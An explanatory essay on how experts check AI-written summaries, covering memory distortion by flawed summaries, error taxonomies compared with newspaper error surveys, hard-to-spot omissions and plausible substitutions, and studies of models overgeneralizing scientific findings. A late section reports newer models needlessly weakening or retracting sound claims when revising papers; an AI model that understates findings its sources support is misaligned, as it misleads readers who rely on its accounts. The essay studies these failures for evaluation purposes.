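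Of the people who read an accurate summary, 83.6% chose the right sign, compared with 44.8% of those who read the altered one, which is about what guessing would give. Participants' memory was otherwise good, with an average score of 91.4% on the other 11 questions, according to Khusainov (2026) in *Ошибочные резюме ИИ могут искажать воспоминания о событиях*, a Russian account of the study.

Part of the gap must come from the accurate summary, which reminded its readers of the right answer. It is also hard to tell whether the altered summary changed people's memories. Some may never have noticed the sign and learned about it from the text, and others may have remembered it but trusted the text over their own memory. None of these people would have marked the wrong sign as an error, so for a spot check it hardly matters which happened.

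Telling participants that an AI system wrote the summary did not make them significantly more accurate. Among those who read the wrong sign in the summary, 46.3% of participants told it came from an AI system answered correctly, compared with 43.4% of those told a professional transcriber had written it. Trust in AI made no significant difference either, as Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026) also reports. Skeptical readers may not notice the influence. In *First Impressions* (2026), participants who had both user reviews and AI summaries ranked the summaries as less influential than the reviews. But the summaries were the more influential source about twice as often as participants ranked them so.

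Other experiments support the same conclusion, though less strongly. *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok, Chan and colleagues, 2025) tested misleading AI summaries and misleading chatbots on 180 people who had read an article. The chatbots produced more false memories, but the effect of the misleading summary alone could have been chance, according to Hedrih (2026) in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) had 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident and tested how an AI-generated police report affected what they remembered a day later. Errors in the report could distort memory. Actively reviewing the report gave partial protection, the researchers explain in *Can Current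 Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026). This is encouraging for experts because a spot check consists of active review.

A cardiologist who has taught a famous trial for ten years is surely harder to mislead than someone who saw a cartoon once. The participants in the experiments are more like a manager checking the AI minutes of yesterday's meeting, or a doctor checking an AI note of a consultation. But experts also half-remember many details. The cardiologist may be sure that the trial was large but have only a vague idea whether it enrolled 4,700 patients or 7,400, so either number will feel familiar in a summary.

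The cardiologist could guard against this by taking five minutes before opening the summary to write down the main trials in the field, their approximate size, what they found and how certain the findings are. In experiments in 1978 with 1,242 participants, Elizabeth Loftus and two colleagues found that misleading information did more damage just before a memory test than right after the event. A reader who checks a summary from memory as they go sees any misleading information just before relying on their memory.

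Notes also help with omissions. Anyone who had written "car hits pedestrian" before reading those 19 summaries would have seen at once what was missing. But notes can be wrong, and they cover only what the expert thought of in advance. The expert should check the record before marking an error when a note and the summary conflict, and should also check it for any claim the notes don't cover.

### Do experts pounce on trivia?

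The biomedical researcher who defended newspapers against Crichton suspected that experts are too eager to find fault. This charge combines two claims, that experts mark things that are fine and that they make too much of real errors.

Surveys of news sources offer some reassurance about how much weight experts give to the errors they find. American sources rated the seriousness of errors on a seven-point scale, and the average for every type of factual error was below the midpoint of 4. The averages ranged from 1.9 for misspellings to 3.3 for wrong addresses. Irish sources gave similarly low ratings. People who find a mistake in a story about themselves can apparently mark it and still regard it as minor. But these sources were mostly officials and business people, and a scientist reading a stranger's account of their life's work may be less forgiving.

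Evaluators have three common safeguards, and each deals with a different part of the problem.

Blind marking means hiding from the expert who or what wrote the text. An evaluator can mix AI summaries with human ones in the same format and ask the expert to mark them all. This guards against both a grudge toward AI systems and the leniency that Blankenburg suspected among acquaintances. If the expert finds as many faults in summaries by respected colleagues as in the AI summaries, the evaluator can conclude little about AI from those faults. Blinding doesn't correct an expert's factual mistakes, and it fails if the expert recognizes the machine's style.

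A second expert can catch errors the first one missed, but the result depends on how the evaluator combines their marks. Suppose two experts each catch 80% of errors and wrongly mark 2% of correct claims, and that their mistakes are independent. If the evaluator counts every claim that either expert marked, the detection rate rises to 96% and the false-alarm rate to about 4%. If the evaluator counts only the claims that both marked, the false-alarm rate falls to 0.04%, but the detection rate drops to 64%. It is usually better to have the experts mark separately and then look up the claims they disagree on.

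Real judges' mistakes are not independent, though. Two cardiologists who learned from the same outdated textbook will mark the same correct claim as wrong. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, all five language models rejected the same 78 sentences, but the annotator found 17 of them to be supported by the source or too unclear to judge. Agreement among judges is stronger evidence when their training and sources of information differ.

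Written criteria define in advance what counts as an error. They might allow outside knowledge, accept figures rounded to the nearest hundred, and require judges to record separately whether a claim is wrong and how much it matters. Recording these separately is the best protection against giving trivial errors too much weight, because the expert can mark a misspelled name as an error and rate its importance 1 out of 7. Ding and colleagues used stricter procedures than most. Their two annotators first had to pass a quiz on hard cases, then followed a decision tree for each sentence and cited a web page whenever they relied on outside knowledge. Software rejected any label that conflicted with the annotator's intermediate answers.

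Criteria like these make verdicts consistent, but judges can apply a bad rule consistently. If the rule counts every rounded number as wrong, two experts will agree on a long list of trivial errors. A general rule also can't determine how much an error matters, because that depends on how the reader will use the summary. A journalist may be unaffected by a wrong patient count that would be decisive for someone planning the next trial.

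## What kinds of error are there, and which ones can an expert see?

Even an expert who marks a summary claim by claim will see some kinds of error more easily than others. A cardiologist can spot a wrong drug name from memory, but probably won't notice that a summary has credited one researcher's words to another. The results of a spot check therefore depend on the kinds of error in the summary and what the expert needs in order to see them.

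### The errors that news sources report

The questionnaires that researchers send to news sources combine Mitchell Charnley's 1936 list of objective errors with the subjective errors that Fred Berry and later researchers added. Porlezza and colleagues report how often American and Swiss sources marked each kind of error and how serious they rated it, from 1 (minor) to 7 (major).

| Error | Type | US stories | US severity | Swiss stories | Swiss severity |
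|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essential information missing | Subjective | 27.9% | 3.0 | 34.5% | 2.7 |
| Quotes distorted | Subjective | 21.3% | 2.9 | 28.0% | 2.6 |
| Misquoted | Objective | 21.0% | 3.0 | 26.5% | 2.5 |
| Story sensationalized | Subjective | 18.3% | 3.2 | 21.0% | 2.7 |
| Headline wrong | Objective | 14.7% | 3.1 | 26.6% | 2.4 |
| Numbers wrong | Objective | 12.9% | 2.8 | 12.4% | 2.6 |
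| Numbers misleading | Subjective | 12.7% | 3.1 | 14.3% | 2.7 |
| Story understated | Subjective | 10.6% | 2.9 | 4.7% | 2.0 |
| Misspelling | Objective | 10.0% | 1.9 | 12.9% | 1.7 |
| Job title wrong | Objective | 8.5% | 2.6 | 11.6% | 2.7 |
| Name wrong | Objective | 3.4% | 3.1 | 8.0% | 3.6 |
| Location wrong | Objective | 2.7% | 2.9 | 3.1% | 3.3 |
| Time wrong | Objective | 2.2% | 2.6 | 4.3% | 2.7 |
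| Date wrong | Objective | 2.2% | 3.1 | 3.1% | 3.0 |
| Address wrong | Objective | 1.7% | 3.3 | 2.7% | 3.1 |
| Age wrong | Objective | 1.4% | 2.6 | 2.6% | 2.2 |

The errors that are easiest to verify were the rarest. In the American figures, wrong ages, addresses, dates, times and locations add up to only about 6% of the total, while missing information alone makes up 16%. Someone who checked a story only for the easily verified errors would miss most of what its sources complained about. Still, American sources rated a wrong address as the most serious factual error, perhaps because it can send readers to the wrong place.

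The surveys can't show which kind of detail is the least reliable, because they didn't count how many ages, dates or quotations the stories contained. Their percentages are shares of all stories, and many stories don't mention anyone's age. If only one story in ten gave an age, an age error in 1.4% of all stories would mean that 14% of the stories that gave an age got one wrong. Reporters may therefore be less reliable about ages and addresses than the low percentages suggest.

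The table also partly reflects who marked the errors. People in a news story know what they told the reporter, so they are well placed to notice a misquotation. An expert reading an AI summary of other people's work doesn't have that memory and will notice far fewer misquotations, even if there are just as many.

### How researchers classify errors in AI summaries

Researchers who study AI summaries usually compare them with the source text. In 2020 Joshua Maynez and colleagues divided errors into intrinsic ones, which contradict the source, and extrinsic ones, which add something the source doesn't support. If an article says the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019 and the summary says the regulator rejected it, the error is intrinsic. Cossio still treats a version of this distinction as fundamental in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*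 (2025).

Later schemes classify contradictions by which part of the sentence is wrong, an approach Artidoro Pagnoni and colleagues introduced in 2021. *InFi-Check* (2026), a scheme for testing automatic fact-checkers, gives examples of the main types. Naming *Bless This House* instead of *My Fair Lady* as an actress's last stage role is an entity error. Turning "10 students and 2 teachers" into "2 students and 10 teachers" is a circumstance error. A predicate error changes what happened, as when a forecast that cinemas "should still reach" $9 billion in sales becomes a statement that they reached it.

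Two schemes from 2024 kept wrong entities and wrong relations between entities on the list, and each added new types of error. Junyi Li and colleagues added overclaiming, outdated information and incomplete answers. Abhika Mishra and colleagues added invented and subjective statements.

Unsupported additions can far outnumber contradictions. *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025) classified 95% of the faithfulness errors in summaries of book-length texts as extrinsic and only 5% as intrinsic. An unsupported claim can still be true, as many were in the financial answers that Zhou and colleagues checked, so the 95% figure doesn't show that the systems were mostly making things up.

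For news, the most detailed current scheme is the EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025). The EBU is the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, and journalists from 22 broadcasters supplied the examples. The toolkit lists 38 kinds of failure. Twenty of them concern how an assistant cites its sources or behaves, for instance by taking an overconfident tone. The other 18 concern the content of the answer, and many of these would be familiar to Charnley and Berry:

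- ChatGPT attributed a quotation from Ukraine's economy minister to President Zelensky.
- ChatGPT gave seven as the number of bird flu cases in "the UK and Europe", when that was the number for the UK alone.
- Copilot presented the White House's account of how it had calculated tariffs as a fact, although several economists had disputed it.
- ChatGPT wrote that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 extreme weather events. It left out that only 29 of the events had enough data for anyone to tell.

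The last example contains two correct numbers and gives a badly wrong impression. An expert who looked up both would find nothing to mark.

Medicine has its own schemes for classifying errors. In *PERCS* (Salvi, Chawla and colleagues, 2025), two physicians corrected 2,000 AI-written summaries of medical abstracts, each aimed at laypeople, premedical students, researchers in other fields or medical experts. They used 11 error types, including familiar ones such as entity errors ("50 mg" for "5 mg"), omissions, contradictions and "jumping to conclusions" ("may help" becomes "proven cure").

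Three of the 11 error types are mistakes in material the AI system adds to help the reader: wrong definitions, synonyms and background. A summary for laypeople might explain insulin incorrectly even though the abstract never explains it. A physician can catch that without opening the abstract, so a summary that explains a lot gives an expert more to check from memory. After two rounds of training on 32 summaries, the physicians agreed almost perfectly on which sentences had which errors.

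### Matching the two lists

The newspaper and AI categories overlap a good deal. The last column of this table shows what an expert normally needs in order to see each error.

| In surveys of news sources | In schemes for AI summaries | What the expert needs |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong name, job title or location | Wrong entity | Knowledge of the subject |
| Wrong number, age, time or date | Wrong number or circumstance | Knowledge of the subject if the figure is well known, otherwise the source text |
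| No category | Wrong relation, such as a false cause | Knowledge of the subject |
| Misquotation | Altered or invented quotation | The source text |
| Distorted quotation | Wrong attribution, or opinion given as fact | The source text |
| Wrong headline | Contradiction of the source's main point | The source text |
| No category | Addition that the source doesn't support | The source text, or knowledge of the subject if the addition is also false |
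| Sensationalized story | Overstatement | The source text, or knowledge of how strong the evidence is |
| Misleading number | Wrong scope or missing context | Knowledge of what was left out |
| Essential information missing | Omission | Knowledge of what was left out |

Surveys of news sources have no category for unsupported additions because a newspaper story usually has no single source text to compare it with. Schemes for classifying errors in AI summaries have little need for a misspelling category because models rarely misspell words.

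An invented example shows how this works. Suppose a news report describes a trial in Basel in which 412 heart-failure patients took either a new diuretic or a placebo for six months. Patients on the diuretic could walk 18 meters further in a six-minute test. Nine of them developed kidney problems, compared with two on the placebo. The lead investigator, Anna Meier, called the result "a modest gain", and an outside cardiologist, Paul Roth, called it "a real step forward". An AI system summarizes the report like this:

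> A Basel trial of 421 heart-failure patients found that a new diuretic, which works by slowing the pulse, greatly improves walking. Lead investigator Anna Meier called it "a real step forward". The drug is already on sale in Germany.

There are six faults here. A cardiologist who had never heard of the trial would certainly see one of them, the claim that diuretics work by slowing the pulse, because they work by making the body shed fluid. The cardiologist might also doubt that any diuretic "greatly improves" walking. But 421 looks as plausible as 412, and the quotation doesn't seem odd.

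With the report open, the cardiologist could correct the number, the quotation and "greatly". They would also find that the report doesn't mention Germany, which leaves open whether the drug is on sale there. The kidney problems are harder to catch because the summary omits them, so there is no sentence to check. The cardiologist would have to read the report and ask what the summary should have included, or know that diuretics can harm the kidneys and wonder why the summary doesn't mention side effects. Anna Meier would notice the false quotation at once.

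So the cardiologist, working from memory, finds one error and perhaps suspects another. The first error is some evidence about how well the system understands medicine, but very little about how accurately it copies numbers or quotations.

### Mistakes people make and mistakes models make

People who have spent years reading human writing may look for the wrong mistakes in AI summaries. In *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026) sorted 234 corrections that the Japanese newspaper *Nikkei* printed between 2020 and 2023. They counted 121 wrong words, 79 wrong numbers, 30 mistakes involving whole phrases and 4 grammatical slips. The largest subgroup, with 57 cases, was wrong names of people, places and organizations, such as Washington State instead of Oregon.

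They then applied the same categories to 620 false answers by AI models from two existing test collections. Three categories that made up 21% of the newspaper's mistakes had only one case among all the AI answers:

- choosing the wrong written character for a word or name that sounds the same (23 of the newspaper's corrections);
- getting the size of a number wrong, such as 2 tons for 20,000 tons (15);
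- using the wrong unit or period, such as a price per barrel for a price per gallon (11).

When the models got a number wrong, they mostly gave one with as many digits as the correct number. When they got a name wrong, they often gave another of the same type, such as a different former Japanese prime minister. These errors look more plausible than writing 2 tons instead of 20,000.

The comparison is rough. The AI answers were replies to questions, not summaries, and 375 of them came from a collection built by deliberately prompting a model to produce false answers. The newspaper's mistakes are not a representative sample either, since papers correct so few of their errors. None of the 11 categories covers omissions, the most common complaint in the American and Swiss surveys. Japanese journalists surely leave things out too, but newspapers seldom print corrections for omissions.

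Other evidence suggests that models make fewer obvious slips. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), specialists associated human summaries with grammatical errors and missing words, such as "inhalation of 100%" without the word for oxygen, and took a lack of mistakes as a sign of AI. *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* (2026) found that most errors were subtle inaccuracies or unsupported inferences, not wholesale inventions. Some of these summaries were largely accurate but gave wrong dates or put events in the wrong order. A careless human summary often has visible slips, so a reader who relies on that clue will trust a careless AI summary too much.

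### Are plausible errors harder to spot?

In 1981, Erickson and Mattson asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. Most people answer "two", even though they know the Ark was Noah's. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* reports that, across four such questions, participants who knew the right name still missed the wrong one 52.3% of the time. When the researchers moved the wrong name to the start of a statement and asked whether it was true, the figure fell to 26.5%. The effect disappeared when the question named Nixon instead of Moses.

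*Moses Illusions, Fast and Slow* (2025) attributes the effect to how closely the wrong word is related in meaning to the right one. This makes AI summaries harder to check, because the mistakes Iwamoto and colleagues found in the AI answers included replacing a name with a closely related one. Cantor and Marsh (2017), in *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*, found that people were less likely to miss such errors in their own field, but still missed some.

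Tests with AI-written text had similar results. In *Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024), readers who had been warned about hallucinations detected 57% of the major ones and only 32% of the minor ones. Part of that gap may be because a major hallucination gives the reader more to notice.

Simple slips can be hard to see too. In *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, two radiology residents proofread 100 reports containing 64 errors. One caught 39% of the errors that confused left and right, and the other caught 28%. The AI model DeepSeek-R1 caught 94%. There were few such errors, so these rates are imprecise, but the difference between the model and the residents is too large to be chance. A sentence with "left" in place of "right" still reads well. An error seems to be hard to spot when the wrong word fits the sentence, whether the cause was a slip or a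 misunderstanding.

Errors that clash with common sense are easier to spot. Iwamoto and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to find planted errors in Japanese news articles without looking anything up. It found 39% of the wrong words overall and did relatively well on wrong units and wrong numbers of digits. The researchers note that anyone would question a report that the world's heaviest person weighed 635 grams, even without knowing that the true figure was 635 kilograms. *Large language models for error detection in radiology reports* tested four older models, which caught 88% of numerical errors but only 70% of errors of interpretation.

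The type of error seems to matter much less when the reader has just seen what the text describes. In *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents*, Zhu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) showed 27 people a picture for six seconds and then a sentence about it, one word at a time. Participants caught 91% of wrong relations, 89% of wrong entities and 86% of wrong attributes, such as the number of objects. These differences could easily be due to chance. Participants judged only 84% of all sentences correctly, which implies that they also rejected about a fifth of the accurate ones.

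Zhu and colleagues also recorded brain activity. Within about a tenth of a second, participants' brains responded more strongly to wrong words they caught than to ones they missed. This suggests that people often miss an error because it never catches their attention, not because they consider it and decide it is fine.

Errors that are hard to spot can still be serious. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, physicians who tried an AI tool for summarizing patient records reported that it had described a patient's narrowed heart valve as "severe" instead of "moderate", which could have led to the wrong treatment. Fabrications may be worse on average. In *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation*, five of the six fabrications were major errors, compared with five of the twelve errors of context,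 though these numbers are very small.

People's reports of AI errors probably also overstate how common the easily noticed kinds are. Students in *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) mostly described invented citations and facts, which the study attributes partly to the expertise needed to spot flawed reasoning. Zhang and colleagues examined summaries that people had passed as faithful and still found swapped names and attributes, distorted events, overstatements, wrong attributions and unsupported content.

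### Omissions

Missing information was the most common complaint in the newspaper surveys, and it may be the most common problem in AI summaries too. The best evidence comes from AI scribes, which listen to a medical consultation and write the doctor's notes. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports that omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors in three published audits.

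But a companion study of three commercial scribes, *One note in three* (2026), found a much smaller share. Its first search for omissions found 1,284 candidates, but verification confirmed only 6.1% of them, compared with 24.6% of suspected fabrications. If omissions had been confirmed at the same rate as fabrications, they would have been the largest group. Every summary leaves things out, so the number of omissions depends heavily on how strict the judge is about what should have been included. The number of false statements depends less on the judge's strictness.

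AI checkers are especially poor at finding omissions. Fox and colleagues removed, added or altered one fact in accurate clinical notes, then tested whether AI judges scored the flawed note below the original. Random guessing would succeed half the time. Eight judge designs succeeded in 79% to 94% of cases where a fact was added or altered, but in only 50% to 63% of cases where one was removed. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewers. Together the reviewers caught 93, and the seven they missed were all omissions.

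Physicians don't seem to share this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite a separate experiment in which physicians caught planted omissions about as often as planted factual errors. A fixed format can help, because a doctor who finds nothing under "allergies" in a clinical note can see that something may be missing. A summary of a policy report has no such format, so its omissions may be harder for an expert to notice.

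Fox and colleagues improved the AI judges by having them first list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. Rewording the question "Is anything missing?" didn't help. The more sensitive of their two versions found only 37% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6% of the complete ones. Both versions failed when the note repeated the missing fact under another heading.

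A human expert can use the same method by listing what the source establishes before reading the summary. The expert should catch more omissions with this list than with notes written from memory, especially in the parts of the summary they know least about.

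## Can a summary be right overall and wrong in its details, or the reverse?

Experts mostly check a summary's details, while readers mostly remember its gist, and either can be wrong without the other. The invented Basel trial illustrates all four combinations of right and wrong gist and details. Its 412 patients took a new diuretic or a placebo. Those on the diuretic walked 18 meters further, a modest gain, but nine of them developed kidney problems, compared with two on the placebo.

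| | Right gist | Wrong gist |
|---|---|---|
| Right details | In a trial of 412 patients, a new diuretic modestly improved walking, by 18 meters, but more patients developed kidney problems. | Heart-failure patients should switch to a new diuretic. In a trial of 412 patients, those who took it could walk 18 meters further. |
| Wrong details | In a trial of 421 patients, a new diuretic modestly improved walking, by 16 meters, but more patients developed kidney problems. | In a trial of 421 patients, a new diuretic greatly improved walking, by 81 meters, and caused no kidney problems. |

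A cardiologist who checks the details can tell the top row from the bottom row, but not the left column from the right. The summary that tells patients to switch would pass, because both of its numbers are correct. The one with 421 patients and 16 meters would fail on both numbers, although it would mislead hardly anyone. The last summary would also fail, and its errors would reveal a wrong gist, because the 81 meters and the denial of kidney problems make the message wrong. So a spot check of details catches a wrong gist only if the gist depends on a detail the expert checked.

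### Wrong details, right gist

For *In the Funhouse Mirror* (2013), her Columbia University dissertation, Ruth Palmer interviewed 83 people who had been named in newspaper stories in the New York area and a southwestern city. She let them describe errors in their own words instead of ticking boxes on a questionnaire. By her conservative estimate, 60% to 70% of the stories contained something the interviewee considered inaccurate. Many didn't mention the errors until she asked, and some had forgotten them.

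A woman Palmer calls Alegra had fallen ill during pregnancy and lost her baby. She agreed to appear in the newspaper so that other pregnant women would hear about the danger. The article got the length of her coma wrong by a month, described a seizure as near-fatal when it wasn't, and quoted her as saying "nonchalance", a word she told Palmer she had never used. None of this bothered her, because the article still gave the warning.

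Palmer's explanation is that people judge an error by its effects. Her interviewees mostly asked whether it got in the way of what they wanted from the story or hurt their reputation. Chuck, an ardent Democrat who had witnessed an arson, asked a newspaper to correct a line that tied the suspect to the local Democratic Party because he feared people would use it against the party. He said it would have been irrelevant if the paper had put a pickup truck ten feet too far north. For him the issue was "to what degree does this error make a difference?" Palmer's explanation would also account for the low severity scores in the newspaper surveys.

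People who expected a bad article also minded its errors less, and praise from friends and family could make a mistake seem unimportant. *The New York Post* misquoted a student named Dudley, but he still bought copies for his relatives.

The interviews are good evidence that a story can get facts wrong and still deliver its message, but they don't reliably show how often this happens, because the people in a story want different things from it than its readers do. Tim told a reporter that his tutoring business was doing well, and the article portrayed it as struggling. He wasn't very upset, partly because he thought the story might discourage competitors. But a reader who wanted to know how his business was coping with the recession would have learned the opposite of the truth.

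A person's judgment of the same text can also change. Norma, a leader in the conservative Tea Party movement, was delighted with a *New York Times* article about it and picked up five copies. Then friends and strangers wrote to her that the article lumped her group with white supremacists. She reread it and decided it was misleading.

### Right details, wrong gist

One of Palmer's interviewees, Ira, appeared in a tabloid story about men whose video games were threatening their relationships. The story contained no factual errors, but it left out that he played games because he reviewed them for a living. He and his wife had gone along with the reporter's idea and posed for photographs, so a fact-checker who called them to confirm their quotations would have found nothing wrong.

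Gary Hanson and Stan Wearden of Kent State University looked for this problem in television news, in a study published by NewsLab. They recorded news programs from all five of Cleveland's local stations and randomly sampled 100 people interviewed in them. Each person received a tape of the story and a questionnaire modeled on the newspaper surveys, and 85 replied.

These sources found few errors in basic facts. None reported a wrong age, address or location, while 2% reported a wrong name, 6% a wrong job title, and 12% other factual errors. Complaints about the overall picture were more common: 34% said the story left out important information, 20% said it took their interview out of context, 17% said it exaggerated the event's importance, and 16% called it sensationalized.

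NewsLab concludes that sources were much more critical of the stories' overall accuracy than of their facts. But it reports no rating of overall accuracy, so the conclusion depends on how we interpret the complaints about omissions and context. Television stories leave out most of every interview, and the person who gave it remembers what is missing. Palmer found the same reaction to print stories. One woman expected an article to be all about her because the reporter had spent so much time with her, and she was surprised that he had interviewed other people.

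The complaints about context and exaggeration are probably a better guide to how many stories misled viewers. That would put the share near one in five, though with 85 replies the true figure could easily be 8 points higher or lower. The Cleveland sources also took factual errors seriously. They rated wrong job titles 5.4 on a seven-point scale of seriousness and incomplete interviews only 3.7, although only about five people had reported a wrong title.

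AI systems can also get every detail right but leave out a lot. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) tested models on questions about papers on microbes and cancer. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had no hallucinations or distortions in 75 answers each, but GPT-5 left out something the experts had included in 67 of its answers, and Gemini in 68. Most of these omissions probably did no harm. The models also included correct information that the experts had left out, in 62 of GPT-5's answers and 51 of Gemini's, so the experts and models often just chose different details to include. Leaving out the main event is more serious, as in the summaries of a car crash that never mentioned that the car hit someone.

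### AI summaries that stretch a finding

A summary can also get the gist wrong by making a finding sound broader than it was. The largest study of this in AI summaries is Peters and Chin-Yee's *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (2025), which covers 4,900 summaries by ten models. Of these, 4,300 summarized 200 abstracts, half from leading medical journals and half from general science journals such as *Nature* and *Science*. The other 600 summarized 100 full articles on clinical studies.

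The researchers looked for three ways in which a conclusion can become broader:

- A statement about a particular group becomes a "generic", a statement about a whole category with no "some" or "75%" to limit it.
- A past-tense result becomes a present-tense one, so that a treatment that "was effective" in a study "is effective".
- A description becomes a recommendation, as when a study's support for the Mediterranean diet becomes advice that doctors should consider it.

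They called a text's conclusion "generalized" if it had any of these features and "restricted" if it had none. Two experts coded the texts, and a third person coded 100 of the texts without knowing which were AI summaries and mostly agreed with the experts. The researchers then compared how many originals and how many summaries had generalized conclusions. They did not judge whether a broader conclusion was true.

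All ten models were asked simply to summarize the 100 medical abstracts, and six were asked to summarize them again without introducing any inaccuracies. The table shows how many of each model's 100 summaries had a generalized conclusion.

| Text | Plain request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 | – |
| Claude 2 | 19 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
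| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | – |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | – |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51 | – |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Asking for accuracy made the problem worse for every model that got both requests except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that telling a model to avoid inaccuracies may work like telling a person not to think of a pink elephant, but they didn't test this. They also suspect that the people who rate answers during training prefer confident, widely applicable ones. Lowering the "temperature", which controls how random a model's wording is, reduced the problem.

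The paper recommends Claude, whose summaries did not differ significantly from the originals. This is generous to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the newest version tested. It had 40 generalized conclusions and ChatGPT-4.5 had 41, yet the paper counts ChatGPT-4.5, but not Claude, among the models that significantly overgeneralized. The number of generalized conclusions also rose with each version of Claude.

For the full articles, the researchers compared summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek with ones that experts had written for doctors in *NEJM Journal Watch*. The experts' conclusions were not significantly broader than those in the articles. The paper describes the AI summaries as nearly five times as likely to contain broad generalizations, but this figure is a ratio of odds (the odds are the number of summaries with such a generalization divided by the number without). If 30% of the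 expert summaries had one, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that about 68% of the AI summaries did, a little over twice the share.

People overstated this study's findings too. *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, the announcement from Peters's university, Utrecht, says that chatbots produce "inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases. The 73% comes from one model with one prompt, and the study measured whether conclusions were broader than the original's, not whether they were inaccurate.

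### Is the abstract a fair standard?

In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch objects to judging AI summaries against abstracts, which are unusually cautious and compressed. Grawitch argues that researchers interpret their results in the discussion section, where they routinely generalize far more than the AI summaries did, and that readers expect a summary to explain what a finding means. On this view, the study shows that AI summaries depart from the wording of abstracts, but not whether they exaggerate or make reasonable inferences.

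The study's examples partly support him. One abstract said that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" of a certain kind of extra heartbeat. ChatGPT wrote that it "does not significantly increase" them, and the study counted this as an overgeneralization. Few readers would draw different conclusions about coffee from the two versions.

In a more serious example, an abstract reported that two specific doses of the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people, without affecting their body mass index. LLaMA 3.3's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people. A doctor could reasonably want to know that the evidence covered only half a year.

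Peters and Chin-Yee anticipate the objection and reply that someone who asks only for a summary of a text should get what the text says. Their test on full articles also weakens the objection, because articles include discussion sections and the AI summaries were still more likely to have generalized conclusions. Abstracts may also not be so cautious. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) had an AI model rate how strongly papers stated their main result in different sections. Outside the social sciences and humanities, claims tended to be stronger in the abstract than in the discussion. If that is right, the abstract is often too lenient a standard for judging a summary.

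How much a change of wording matters also depends on who reads it. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) showed research conclusions to 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees. Laypeople rated generic statements, such as "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events", as more widely applicable and more credible than most scientists did. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek rated them higher still. An expert who checks a summary may therefore mentally fill in the missing limits without noticing, and approve a sentence that will mislead a patient.

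### Do newer models still do this?

Nobody seems to have repeated the full experiment on 2026 models. Grawitch informally tested the experiment's three prompts on just one article, the study's own, with ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the same generalizations did not reliably appear.

The closest large study is about certainty rather than scope. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five models, most of them small, rewrite single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. When the models paraphrased scientific findings, 37.5% to 64% of the paraphrases expressed a different degree of certainty from the original. Most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise the certainty as to lower it. In one case, a radiologist had listed a lung disease as a possible explanation for a scan finding, and the model gave it as the explanation. Prompts designed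 to preserve certainty helped somewhat, unlike the accuracy request in the 2025 study. An AI judge compared the sentences' certainty. It matched the average human view better than a typical individual did, but people often disagreed about which of two sentences sounded more certain.

The newest evidence shows models weakening claims instead. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, asked 12 models to revise paragraphs from computer science papers so that they would withstand peer review. GPT-4o weakened or narrowed 15% of the claims and retracted almost none. GPT-6-astra weakened or narrowed 38% and retracted another 8%. It did much the same when asked for scientific accuracy, but not when asked only to polish the text.

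Some of this caution was justified. When two PhD students compared a sample of GPT-6-astra's changes with the full papers, they agreed that 28 were warranted and 10 were unnecessary. One of the unnecessary changes cast doubt on a result that the paper's data confirmed. Revising a paragraph is a different task from summarizing a paper, so we can't conclude that new models' summaries are too cautious. But experts should now check for understatement as well as exaggeration.

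### When a detail carries the gist

Some details can be wrong without affecting a summary's message, while errors in others can reverse it. The same kind of slip can be minor or serious. Writing 421 patients instead of 412 and writing 81 meters instead of 18 both swap two digits, but only the second error turns a modest gain into a large one.

Negations nearly always matter. If ChatGPT had dropped "not" from its sentence about coffee, that one-word error would have given readers the opposite result.

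Denominators matter when the reader needs to know how common something is. If half of the 412 patients in the Basel trial took the diuretic, nine cases of kidney trouble among them is a rate of about 4%. A summary that correctly reported the nine cases but said only 20 patients took the drug would imply a rate of 45%.

It also matters who did what to whom. Palmer describes how Jon Harris surprised a burglar in his Ohio home. The burglar fired a shot as he fled, and the local paper named Harris as the shooter. The paper had the right people, place and event but swapped the two men's roles. Harris found this funny at first, then asked for a correction because he worked with teenagers.

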